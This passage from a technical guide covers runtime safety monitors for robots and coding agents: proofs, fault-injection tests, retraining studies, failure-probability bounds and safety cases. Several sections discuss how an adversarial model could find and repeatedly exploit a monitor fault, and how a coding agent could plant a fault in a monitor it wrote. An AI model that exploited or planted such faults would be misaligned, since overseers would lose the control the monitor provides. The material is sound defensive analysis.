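| Dongol's framework | Proved for leaks through injected instructions, relative to the reference agent | Proved for models of monitors | No | No |
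| NASA's Simplex framework | Proved | Proved for the switching logic | No | No |
| ModelPlex | Starts from a proved model and checks its fit at runtime | Proved | No | No |
| VeriPhy | Starts from a proved model and checks its fit at runtime | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| VeriGuard | No | No, the user has to confirm the constraints | Proved, with the constraints as the design | No |

Tether's proofs cover the policy but not the translation of system calls, while seL4's proofs cover the code beneath the monitor. No method in the table verifies the coding agent's monitor down to the running program.

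### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Proofs like these are part of a wider debate about whether formal methods can make advanced AI safe. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues grouped several proposals under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. Each combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the AI system's outputs against both before they take effect.

Critics doubt that anyone can get the first two right. They accept that the approach suits closed, well-understood domains, but object that its advocates also present it as an answer to the risks of near-future AI in general. They say a world model simple enough for proofs will either be wrong or allow for so many possibilities that nothing useful passes the check. They also ask why a system with a real guarantee would need runtime monitoring, and want to see a working demonstration.

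Defenders answer that the model of the world only has to be *sound* rather than exact, meaning that it includes everything the real world could do, even if it also includes things that never happen. They restrict their claims to domains such as power grids and supply chains, and agree that the approach doesn't suit chatbots. To handle the remaining errors, they propose a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a backup controller when the two disagree.

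A sound model can restrict the robot's movement. At 2 m/s, the robot needs 3.81 m of clearance if people walk toward it at up to 1.6 m/s, and 6.93 m if the model must also include people running at 4 m/s. A model in which a person could appear anywhere at any moment would also be sound, but it would never let the robot move. The critics are right that soundness alone is worth little. Whether a sound model is also useful depends on the warehouse, and keeping people out of one aisle may help more than improving the proof.

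The objection to runtime monitoring is weaker. The braking proof guarantees that the robot does not hit anyone if the robot and its surroundings fit the model, and ModelPlex checks whether they do. The objection does hold against anyone who promises safety without that condition. It also shows a limit of the defenders' answer, since a monitor may detect a running person only when the robot no longer has room to stop.

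Runtime checks of this kind cannot catch a hazard that the specification omits. The document agent could read unapproved files without departing from its proved model, because the model had no field for documents. Defenders point out that other people can at least inspect an explicit specification. In a narrow domain, they can inspect it thoroughly. One defender's example is a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on an approved list, so the proof about the machine doesn't require predicting which sequences are dangerous. A biosafety board makes that judgement when it compiles the list, and no proof about the machine can correct the board's mistakes.

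## Testing the whole system and retesting after the model is retrained

The proof of the warehouse robot's stopping rule assumes a certain scanner accuracy, floor grip and braking force. If the wheels slip and their sensors report 1.5 m/s while the robot is moving at 2 m/s, the monitor calculates a required clearance of 1.14 m instead of 1.73 m and brakes almost 0.6 m too late, even though its code is correct. Engineers have to test the real robot to find out whether such errors happen and whether the brakes work as assumed. They also have to measure how often the robot stops unnecessarily, because the proof does not limit this.

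### Injecting faults at each interface

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault on purpose and observe how the system responds. Unlike the isolation tests described earlier, which attack the monitor itself, the tests below disturb the information it receives or the commands it sends.

| Interface | Injected fault | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner to monitor | Readings freeze, or something covers the lens | The robot brakes |
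| Wheel sensors to monitor | A wheel slips, so the speed reads low | The monitor detects that the sensors disagree and brakes |
| Model to monitor | Commands arrive malformed, late or in a flood | The monitor still decides correctly and on time |
| Monitor to brakes | A brake command gets lost, or one brake is weak | The robot still stops within its clearance |
| Monitor to file system | The computer crashes while the monitor commits an agent's changes | Files and labels still match after the restart |
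| Monitor to network | An upload times out | The monitor treats the data as having left |

If an attacker can reach a sensor, testers should inject the most harmful error at the worst moment, as well as random faults. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of radio networks, argues that existing guarantees for monitors with imperfect measurements treat the errors as random, whereas an attacker chooses them. A scanner that overstates the clearance at random moments causes an occasional late stop, but an attacker could make it overstate the clearance every time the robot approaches a person. The robot's 0.1 m allowance for scanner error also covers deliberate errors of up to 0.1 m, but not larger ones.

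### Replacing the model with a command generator

As in the isolation tests, testers replace the model with a hostile program, here one that can send any command through the model's interface. The results therefore still apply after the model is retrained.

Purely random commands would miss too many faults. If a fault appears only when the robot receives one particular command out of ten possible ones five times in a row, five random commands trigger it on average once in 100,000 attempts. The generator should also target likely failures, for example by commanding the robot to accelerate toward the nearest obstacle straight after each check, or by sending its worst command just as the fallback returns control.

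The first test for the coding agent is whether its actions reach the monitor at all. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, such as tool calls, direct file writes and background processes. Its test uses no language model and replays 15 fixed actions that cover four of these paths. Each run begins with an action that the policy must refuse, and continues only once the monitor has refused it and logged the refusal. Without this step, a monitor still starting up would look like one that the agent can bypass. A separate sensor in the operating-system kernel records what happened, and the test compares that record with the monitor's log.

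In this test, an action counts as checked if the monitor made a decision about it, whether or not the decision was right. One setup combined permission checks in the agent's own software with a network gateway. It checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a monitor inside the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but missed a network message and all seven tool calls.

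Sistla and colleagues use generated scripts to test Tether's unproved step, the translation of system calls into actions. Their program creates a random chain of file operations for which it can calculate the correct labels, then writes a shell script that carries out each operation in a randomly chosen way, such as a pipeline, a symbolic link or a copy made inside the kernel. If the script sends the confidential inventory through a three-stage pipeline into a temporary file and then into the status report, Tether must label the report Sensitive and refuse to upload it. This method finds faults only in the mechanisms that the generator uses. A generator without hard links could not have found the hard-link error described earlier.

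### Measuring misses, false interventions and stopping time

False interventions have to be measured with the actual guarded model doing its normal work. A command generator is unsuitable because its commands are dangerous far more often than a real model's. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, so that testers can count both the accidents it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. The paper also cites evidence that simulations of the complete system revealed safety violations that tests of the perception component alone had missed.

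Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for such comparisons. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the performance lost when it intervenes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a neural network for landing aircraft by camera, which made errors on about 20% of test images. Three monitors together rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3. These monitors assess whether the network can be trusted on an image and do not check actions, but the trade-off between safety and availability is the same.

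**Missed hazards.** A *demand* is a situation in which the system would cause the hazard if the safety function did not act. If the safety function misses a share p of demands, the chance of n independent demands without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough demands that a safety function with p = 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

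0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The claim therefore takes about 3,000 demands without a miss. If one miss occurs, it takes about 4,740 demands in total.

The demands also have to be independent. A hundred repetitions in each of 30 aisle layouts may reveal little more than 30 demands would, and 30 demands without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 10%. Normal operation produces demands too slowly. If the model creates one dangerous situation a day, collecting 3,000 takes more than eight years. Testers therefore have to create most demands in simulation and use physical tests to check that the simulated robot brakes like the real one.

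If a monitor intervenes falsely once per 10,000 decisions, a robot that makes ten decisions a second will stop unnecessarily about every 17 minutes, or 29 times in an eight-hour shift. Limiting this to one stop per shift requires a rate of 1 in 288,000 decisions. These figures assume that false interventions are spread evenly. In practice, one bad reading may affect several decisions in a row, so testers should measure stops per hour as well as false interventions per decision.

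From 2 m/s, the robot should reach its safe state, a standstill, within 1.3 seconds of the last reading that allowed it to drive on. Testers should measure this time on the real robot with its heaviest permitted load. Nesti and colleagues ran a similar physical test on a machine that has to keep its balance. They pushed it while the complex controller was running, and the monitor switched to the safe controller, which recovered the balance and then handed control back. The monitoring and control code finished within its 4-millisecond cycle in all 10,000 timing samples. At one sample per cycle, 10,000 samples cover only 40 seconds of operation, so testers still need to analyse the worst-case running time.

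### The Terrosi study

More testing of the same system can't show whether the monitor's miss rate will stay the same after the model is retrained. Developers would like to test the monitor once, test each new version of the model on its own, and multiply the two results. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether this works for a simulated car that learns to drive.

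A single neural network drove the car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, and saved it at five stages, C1 to C5. The monitor was a separate program that used no machine learning and stayed the same throughout. It used a laser scanner to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects in front of the car, and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to stop safely.

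The researchers tested each controller in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips, four traffic levels and four random seeds. They first ran each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination, then replayed the recorded run with the monitor running. If the original run had ended in a crash, they let the monitor brake only during the last two seconds before it, and counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. They limited braking because an early false alarm could otherwise have slowed the car so that it never met the danger they wanted to test.

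*Coverage* is the share of these crashes that the monitor prevented. The table shows the results at two of the traffic levels, with crashes given per kilometre.

| Controller | Default traffic: crashes without monitor | Coverage | Crashes with monitor | Twice the vehicles: crashes without monitor | Coverage | Crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
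| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The monitor reduced crashes with every controller. At all four traffic levels, C5 was the safest controller without the monitor but had more crashes than C2 with it. The difference with the monitor was largest with twice the vehicles, where C5 had 18% more crashes than C2, despite having 26% fewer without the monitor. In default traffic the difference was only 4%, which could be due to rounding in the published figures.

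Someone who assumed that the coverage measured with C2 still applied to C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels. The researchers found 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

False alarms occurred in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps. At ten steps a second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds if they are evenly spread, which would make the car unusable. The study left out harm from false alarms, such as another car hitting the test car from behind when it brakes. Terrosi and colleagues note that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that make the monitor brake dangerously.

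All five controllers came from one course of training and were immature. Even C5 crashed about once every 3.4 km in default traffic without the monitor. The researchers present the study as an initial exploration and claim only that the effect can occur, not that it is common. No one appears to have replicated the study since its presentation in September 2022, so how often the effect occurs in well-trained systems is unknown.

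### How the mix of errors changes coverage

Coverage is an average over different kinds of dangerous situation. Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of crashes with cars ahead but only 30% of crashes with cyclists from the side. Over a certain distance, the first controller creates 80 dangerous situations with cars ahead and 20 with cyclists. The monitor misses 8 of those with cars and 14 of those with cyclists, so the car crashes 22 times and coverage is 78%.

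With further training, the controller learns to keep its distance from cars ahead, and dangerous situations with those cars fall to 20. It also learns to drive faster past side roads, and dangerous situations with cyclists rise to 30. The total is half what it was before. The monitor misses 2 of the situations with cars and 21 of those with cyclists, so the car crashes 23 times and coverage is 54%.

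If the number of situations with cyclists had stayed at 20, the car would have crashed only 16 times, but coverage would still have fallen, to 60%. A drop in coverage therefore does not prove that the car has become less safe. If the monitor is as good as before at each kind of situation, total crashes can rise only if a kind it often misses becomes more frequent. This probably happened between C2 and C5.

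Testers can make the results depend less on the model by testing each kind of situation separately. If the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands of every kind, it also misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 in any mixture of them. With ten kinds of situation, this takes about 30,000 demands instead of 3,000. It also works only if the tests cover every kind of situation that a later model could create, and each kind is narrow enough that a new model can't shift the demands toward harder cases within it.

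### What survives retraining

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the model and monitor together after every change to the model. Earlier sections said that a fixed monitor's guarantee survives retraining, such as when a language model regenerates a driver under a fixed mediator. Both claims are correct because they concern different kinds of evidence.

The monitor in the Terrosi study, which had no proof, missed between 24% and 46% of the crashes, depending on the controller and the traffic. The controller determined which situations the monitor faced. The robot's stopping rule has a proof that covers every command, so its monitor misses nothing, whatever the mix of dangerous situations, as long as the assumptions about sensors, floor and brakes hold.

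Retraining can still change how often those assumptions fail. Suppose the new model sends the robot on a shorter route across a loading bay where rain blows in. The robot now spends more time on a wet floor, which the proof does not cover. The false intervention rate can also change, for instance if the new model steers the robot closer to shelves. Testers therefore have to measure both rates again, but they do not have to repeat the proof, which is still valid.

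In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the opposite case, in which the machine changes while the model stays the same. They trained neural networks to steer a simulated vehicle to a target past ten round obstacles, with a monitor that corrected any command that would leave too little room to brake. They then changed the vehicle's mass and braking force without updating the monitor. Collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes and heavy vehicles. At the lowest setting, the brakes had a quarter of the force used in the monitor's calculations, so the vehicle needed four times the distance to stop. Updating the monitor's values eliminated the collisions without retraining, though the monitor intervened more often when the brakes were weak. The simulation was simple and had no sensor noise,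 so the result is stronger evidence that outdated values are dangerous than that updated ones are safe.

Monitors that read the model's internal activity depend on the model much more closely. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise conditions such as harmful requests from the internal activity of two open-weight language models, then changed the models without changing the classifiers. Duan measured the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. After fine-tuning, this chance fell by at least five percentage points in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely, it fell that much in only 1% to 3% of cases. In a separate test, realigning the classifiers to the changed model, without new labelled examples, repaired all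 111 cases that needed repair. A developer using such a classifier as an additional check should retest it after every round of fine-tuning.

### Which evidence each change invalidates

The table assumes that the monitor has a proof for every action and ignores the model's internal signals.

| Change | What stays valid | What it invalidates | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model weights | The proof, the isolation tests and the tests with generated commands | Coverage and false intervention rates measured with the old model | Scenarios with and without the monitor, and a supervised trial on site |
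| New action type, such as a robot arm or a database command | Tests of parts that the new action does not use | The proof, which covered only the old actions, and the list of paths to the outside world | The proof, the search for ways around the monitor and the tests with generated commands, then everything in the first row |
| New sensor for the monitor | The proof of the rule, if the sensor's error and delay stay within its assumptions | The old measurements of error and delay, the sensor fault tests and all measured rates | Calibration, fault injection and stopping tests |
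| New site | The proof that the code follows the rule, and the isolation tests if the hardware and network are the same | Assumptions about floor, people and dust, or about file labels and approved destinations, and all measured rates | Braking tests on the new floor, or a review of labels and network connections, then a supervised trial |
| Worn brakes or heavier loads | The proof of the rule for the old values | The stopping distance and any result that depends on it | Braking tests, then an update of the monitor's values |

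A new camera that feeds only the guarded model belongs in the first row, because nothing on the monitor's side has changed. Developers often make several changes at once. If a software update includes new weights and also lets the coding agent start background processes, the developer has to follow the second row as well.

Some teams run a new model alongside the old one and compare their commands, but carry out only the old model's. This measures how often the monitor would reject the new model's commands in situations that the old model's commands led to. It doesn't test the situations that the new model's own commands would lead to, which determine the monitor's coverage.

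Test results for an earlier model may not still hold when a team goes back to it, either. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) points out that a rollback restores a robot module's parameters, but the environment may have changed since the developers trained that version. If the warehouse has a new row of shelves, the team needs to run the tests for a new site on the old model before relying on its earlier false intervention rate.

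## Estimating the failure probability of model and monitor together

Suppose the warehouse robot's model gives a dangerous command in 1 of every 1,000 situations where it could hurt someone, and its monitor fails in 1 of every 1,000 such situations. Multiplying the two figures to get one accident in a million is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the model does. Usually the monitor is more likely to fail then, so the accident rate is higher than one in a million.

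In this calculation, the demands also include situations where a wrong action would cause the hazard but the model acts correctly by itself. The model fails on a demand if its command would cause the hazard. The monitor fails if it would let such a command through.

### Why failures cluster

Some demands are harder than others. A person standing in good light is easy to detect, but a person in dark clothes crouching at the end of a shelf may be hard for both the model and the monitor to detect. The table assumes that the model and the monitor fail independently within each group of demands.

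| | Easy demands | Hard demands | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of demands | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Model fails | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 100 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Monitor fails | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 100 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Both fail | 1 in 100 million | 81 in 10,000 | About 81 in a million |

Multiplying the overall figures gives 1 in a million, but the true figure is 81 times higher, almost entirely because of the hard demands. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula. If θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each component fails on a particular demand, then:

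P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the model and the monitor tend to fail on the same demands. It can be negative if each tends to handle the demands on which the other fails, but an assessor can rarely be sure of that. In several experiments that Littlewood and Rushby cite, programs written by separate developers for the same task did not fail independently.

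Engineers sometimes defend multiplying the two failure probabilities by saying that both are pessimistic. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, heard this argument for a protection system that was allowed to fail on at most 1 in a million demands. They object that nobody had compared how pessimistic the figures were with how much the failures clustered. If each component fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and an assessor is 90% sure that the failures are no worse than independent, the assessor can claim only that the pair fails on about 1 in 10,000 demands. After 2,000 demands without a failure of the pair, this improves to about 1 in 50,000.

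### The bound for a possibly perfect monitor

Littlewood and Rushby found a different product of probabilities that is safe to use. Their work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so its assessors assumed that it contained faults and required it to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The second is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a component "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that it never violates its safety requirement, however long it runs.

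Let p be the model's probability of failure on demand and q the monitor's probability of imperfection. On each demand, there are four possibilities:

- The model acts safely and the monitor is perfect.
- The model acts safely and the monitor is imperfect.
- The model fails and the monitor is perfect, so the monitor stops the dangerous action.
- The model fails and the monitor is imperfect.

Only the last can lead to the hazard. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about it, which is that an imperfect monitor misses every dangerous command. Then:

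P(hazard) ≤ P(model fails and monitor is imperfect)
= P(model fails | monitor is imperfect) × q
= p × q

The last step is valid because knowing that the monitor contains a fault does not change the probability that the model will fail on this particular demand. If the monitor actually fails on a demand, however, that demand is probably a hard one, and the model is more likely to fail on it too. The worst-case assumption already allows for any amount of clustering of failures on the same demands.

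Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, use an analogy of two urns. One contains every demand the system could meet, and the other contains every program that comparable developers could have written with the same methods. Drawing a faulty program from the second urn does not affect which demand is drawn from the first.

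The two draws are no longer separate if the model trains with the monitor in place. In Neural Simplex, for example, the controller gets no penalty for a dangerous command that the monitor wrongly accepts, and may use that command more often. The model's failure probability then depends on the monitor's faults, so p must be a figure that holds even if the monitor is faulty.

### The result for ordinary and adversarial models

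If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, the hazard occurs on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. This figure averages two cases. There is a 99% chance that the monitor is perfect and stops every dangerous command, and a 1% chance that up to 1 in 1,000 demands lead to an accident.

The difference matters over many demands. Over 10,000 demands, the chance of at least one accident is at most 1%, because an accident requires an imperfect monitor and the chance of that is 1%. If each demand carried a separate risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about 9.5%. However, all robots with the same monitor design share its faults, so a company with 500 of them should plan for a 1% chance that all 500 monitors are faulty, rather than for five faulty monitors.

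An adversarial model may look for a fault in the monitor and use it on every demand, so its p has to be 1. The bound is then 1 × 1/100, or 1 in 100. A perfect monitor will stop every attempt, so an attacker who has failed a hundred times is not necessarily close to succeeding. If the monitor has a fault, the attacker may be able to use it repeatedly. Only a better monitor, or stronger evidence about the present one, can reduce this bound, because p has to stay at 1 however well the model is trained.

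For the coding agent, it is natural to assume p = 1, because anyone who can plant text where the agent will read it may be able to choose its commands. The agent's monitor is also harder to describe as "possibly perfect". Littlewood and Rushby apply that term to a component's whole design and implementation, which for Tether would include the translation of system calls and the Linux kernel. A figure of 1 in 100 is much easier to defend for the robot's stopping rule, which runs on a small dedicated processor.

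The calculation covers only design faults. If the robot's brakes break down on 1 in 100,000 demands, the designer has to add that figure separately.

### When doubts about the two figures are linked

The bound p × q is valid if p and q are known, but an assessor has only estimates. If the model does badly in tests, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the hazard, and so trust the monitor less too.

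Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the hazard, in which case both p and q are practically zero. If they did not, p is 1 in 100 and q is 1 in 10. The averages of p and q are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, as before, and the product of these averages is 1 in 100,000. But the average of p × q is 10% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is ten times higher.

Littlewood and Rushby correct for this with a third figure, C, the probability of a fault common to both components. They assume that such a fault always causes the hazard:

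P(hazard) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q

Here p and q are the assessor's average estimates if there is no common fault. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, based on a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common faults. With the usual p and q, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. If p and q both improve to 1 in 10,000, their product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the bound falls only to about 1 in 100,000 because of C. The assessor with a 10% doubt about the developers could not justify such a small C.

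Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, give bounds that an assessor can use without judging how the doubts are linked. To get the simplest bound, the assessor multiplies the two claimed limits and adds the two doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that q is below 1 in 100 can be at least 90% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 10 million demands. This works because the product of p and q can exceed 1 in 10 million only if either claim is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5% + 5%.

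This is a statement of confidence, and the average failure probability can be far higher. With the same beliefs, the bound on the average is about 5%, because in the worst case both claims are wrong together and p and q are both 1. If the assessor is certain that p is below 1 in 1,000 and q below 1 in 10, the formula gives a bound of about 5 in a million. The paper's worked example has 10 in a million because of an arithmetic slip.

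An assessor who can state how uncertain each estimate is may add one standard deviation to each before multiplying them. For the assessor with doubts about the developers, this gives 0.004 × 0.04, or 1.6 in 10,000, a little above the true average of 1 in 10,000.

### Harm from unneeded interventions

A monitor can also cause harm by acting when it should not. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor triggered a reset that blanked their main displays for a while. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified, so the fault lay in the choice of what to monitor.

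Suppressing alarms can be dangerous too. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor checked for low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

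They therefore treat monitored systems separately, with rates over time and a term for each kind of failure:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × q₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + G × q₂)

The first half covers missed hazards. F is how often the model gives a dangerous command, q₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss one, and M₁ is the rate of misses due to parts the model and monitor share, such as sensors. The second half covers unneeded interventions. Here q₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause them, G is how often they would occur if it did, and M₂ is the rate of unneeded interventions due to shared parts. The cost of a missed hazard is c₁, and the cost of an unneeded intervention is c₂.

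Littlewood and Rushby consider 1 in 1,000 a useful value for q₁. If unneeded interventions are dangerous, q₂ may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless tests show that G is small.

A robot can also stop unnecessarily when its monitor has no fault, because the stopping rule is cautious. The designer should add the measured rate of these stops to M₂. Suppose the model gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, q₁ is 1 in 100, and shared parts cause a miss once in a million hours. Suppose 1 in 10,000 sudden stops also injures someone, for example by tipping a load.

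| Accidents per 100,000 hours | From dangerous commands | From unneeded stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Monitor, one unneeded stop per eight-hour shift | 1.1 | 1.25 | 2.35 |
| Monitor, 29 unneeded stops per shift | 1.1 | 36 | 37 |

With 29 stops per shift, the designer would reduce accidents far more by making the stops gentler or rarer than by improving the proof.

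### Nearly perfect monitors

Testing gives little evidence that a monitor is perfect. A monitor that passes 100,000 tests may have no faults, or it may fail on one demand in ten million. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a monitor *quasi-perfect* if its probability of failure on demand is at most a very small number ε. For a reactor with 100 expected demands in its lifetime, they suggest an ε of about 1 in 10,000, which leaves a 99% chance of no failure.

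If q is now the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

P(hazard) ≤ ε × (1 − q) + p × q

The first term accounts for the rare failures of a quasi-perfect monitor. If ε is 1 in a million and p and q have their usual values, the result is about 1.1 in 100,000.

The small cost of the extra term can pay off when there are very many tests. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, the assessor begins with high confidence that at least 90% of programs developed in this way would be perfect. With ε at 1 in a million, the upper limits on q are:

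| Tests without a failure | q for perfection | q for quasi-perfection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 2.8% | About 1 in a million |

The benefit is large only when the number of tests is well above 1/ε, which is a million here. A simulator might run that many tests of the robot's monitor, but they count only if the simulated demands occur as often as in the warehouse.

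Quasi-perfection does not protect against an adversarial model. The value ε is the monitor's probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand, but such a model can search for the rare demands on which the monitor fails.

### Shared causes of failure

A cause that makes the model and the monitor fail together belongs in C or M₁, not in the product. If glare blinds their shared camera in 1 of 10,000 demands, the system may fail that often even if the monitor's code is perfect, which is ten times the 1 in 100,000 that the product gives.

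| Shared cause | How both can fail | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| One camera feeds both | Glare hides a person from the model and the monitor | Trace every input back to its sensor, including shared filtering software, then blind each sensor in turn |
| One mistaken specification | Both assume that people only walk, and someone runs | Have people who have not read the specification derive the safety rule from the hazard, and investigate every difference |
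| One power supply | A voltage drop corrupts the model's command and delays the monitor | Trace both supplies back to the battery, then lower and cut the voltage while the robot is moving |
| One language model wrote both | The same misunderstanding appears in the robot's control software and in the monitor | Record who or what wrote each part, have someone else write a second monitor from the hazard, and compare their decisions on the same commands |

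The last cause is easy to miss because the two programs may look different and still contain the same mistake. Asking the same language model to review the monitor may not reveal the mistake either. The problem is worse if the guarded model is itself the coding agent that wrote the monitor, because an adversarial agent could plant a fault and use it later, and q would then no longer describe an accidental mistake.

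Littlewood and Rushby mention several established methods for finding shared causes, including zonal analysis, which looks for damage that could arise because pieces of equipment are in the same part of a machine. These methods find only the causes people think to look for, which is a reason to keep C above zero even after a search finds nothing.

### Justifying a figure for imperfection

In principle, q is the share of monitors with a fault among all those that comparable developers would produce with the same methods. But showing by counting, with 95% confidence, that q is at most 1 in 100 would take about 299 comparable monitors without a single faulty one. Nobody is likely to have that many, or to know that none of them has a fault.

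Ordinary development produces imperfect programs far more than 1% of the time. In an experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite, only 6 of 27 versions of a program passed extensive testing without a failure, so at least 78% were imperfect. An assessor who claims a 1% chance that a monitor is imperfect therefore has to explain why this monitor is so much better. The main evidence would be its small size, a proof that covers the running code, and tests that found no failures.

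Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, lists the ways formal verification can go wrong and suggests how much weight to give each. An assessor can use such a list to estimate q, for example by allowing 0.5% for a mistake in the formal version of the rule, 0.3% for a wrong assumption about the processor, and 0.2% for an error in the proof tools. The total of 1% is a valid upper limit even if these problems are linked, provided that no figure is too low and the list is complete. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for well-verified components, but admit that nobody has experience in estimating such probabilities.

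If the final tests or checks reveal a fault, the monitor was imperfect and the claim no longer holds. Littlewood and Rushby say developers must then replace the whole component. Fixing the one fault and keeping the old figure would ignore evidence that the development process produces faults.

An obvious objection is that all these figures are only judgement. A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' paper asked why assessors who could not describe their full beliefs would be more willing to "speculate" about a few values, when the legal consequences of a mistake would be the same. The researchers reply that their method makes the task easier, though still difficult, and that an assessor who cannot give even these values should refuse to do so.

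The objection is correct that if the true q is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the risk could be ten times higher than the bound, and no practical amount of testing may reveal the difference. But leaving out q doesn't avoid the judgement, because anyone who says that a verified monitor makes an adversarial model safe has set q to zero without giving a reason. Stating a figure lets others challenge each part of it and check whether the system would still meet its required integrity level if q were ten times higher. An assessor who can't defend any value below 1 has to use q = 1, which makes the bound equal to p. If the model is adversarial, p is also 1, so the calculation supports no safety claim.

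## Writing the safety case and meeting the standards

A safety case collects the results of the earlier design steps into one argument that people outside the project can check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. A *claim* is a statement that is true or false, such as "the brakes stop the robot within 1.3 seconds". *Evidence*, such as a record of brake tests, establishes a fact. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For the brakes, it has to include a reason why tests on new brakes in March also apply to worn ones in November.

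### The top claim for the warehouse robot

The case starts with one claim about harm. For the warehouse robot, it could be:

In the mapped aisles of this warehouse, at speeds up to 2 m/s and loads up to the maximum, the robot does not move into a person with a force above 190 newtons.

The words "own motion" exclude a person who walks into a robot that is standing still, which no monitor can prevent. The force limit has to come from injury data, and 190 newtons is only an example. A simple model treats the contact as a spring. If v is the robot's speed at contact, k the stiffness of the contact and m the effective mass, the peak force is:

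F = v√(km), where m = (robot's mass × person's mass) / (sum of the two masses)

For a 300 kg robot and a 75 kg person, m is 60 kg. With a stiffness of 60,000 newtons per metre, the robot reaches the limit at only 0.1 m/s, and at 2 m/s the force would be about 3,800 newtons. The robot therefore has to have almost stopped before it touches anyone. Braking from 0.1 m/s to zero takes another 2.5 mm, so the designer can keep the stopping rule. Testers can check the limit with a force gauge.

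### Five supporting claims

If the robot hits someone too hard, at least one of five failures has occurred, and each supporting claim rules out one of them. The failures are that (1) the rule allowed the motion, or one of its assumptions about the scanner, floor or people was false; (2) the motors carried out a command that the monitor had not approved; (3) the model altered or delayed the monitor; (4) the monitor's code did not follow the rule; and (5) the monitor commanded braking in time, but the robot did not stop as expected.

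| Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
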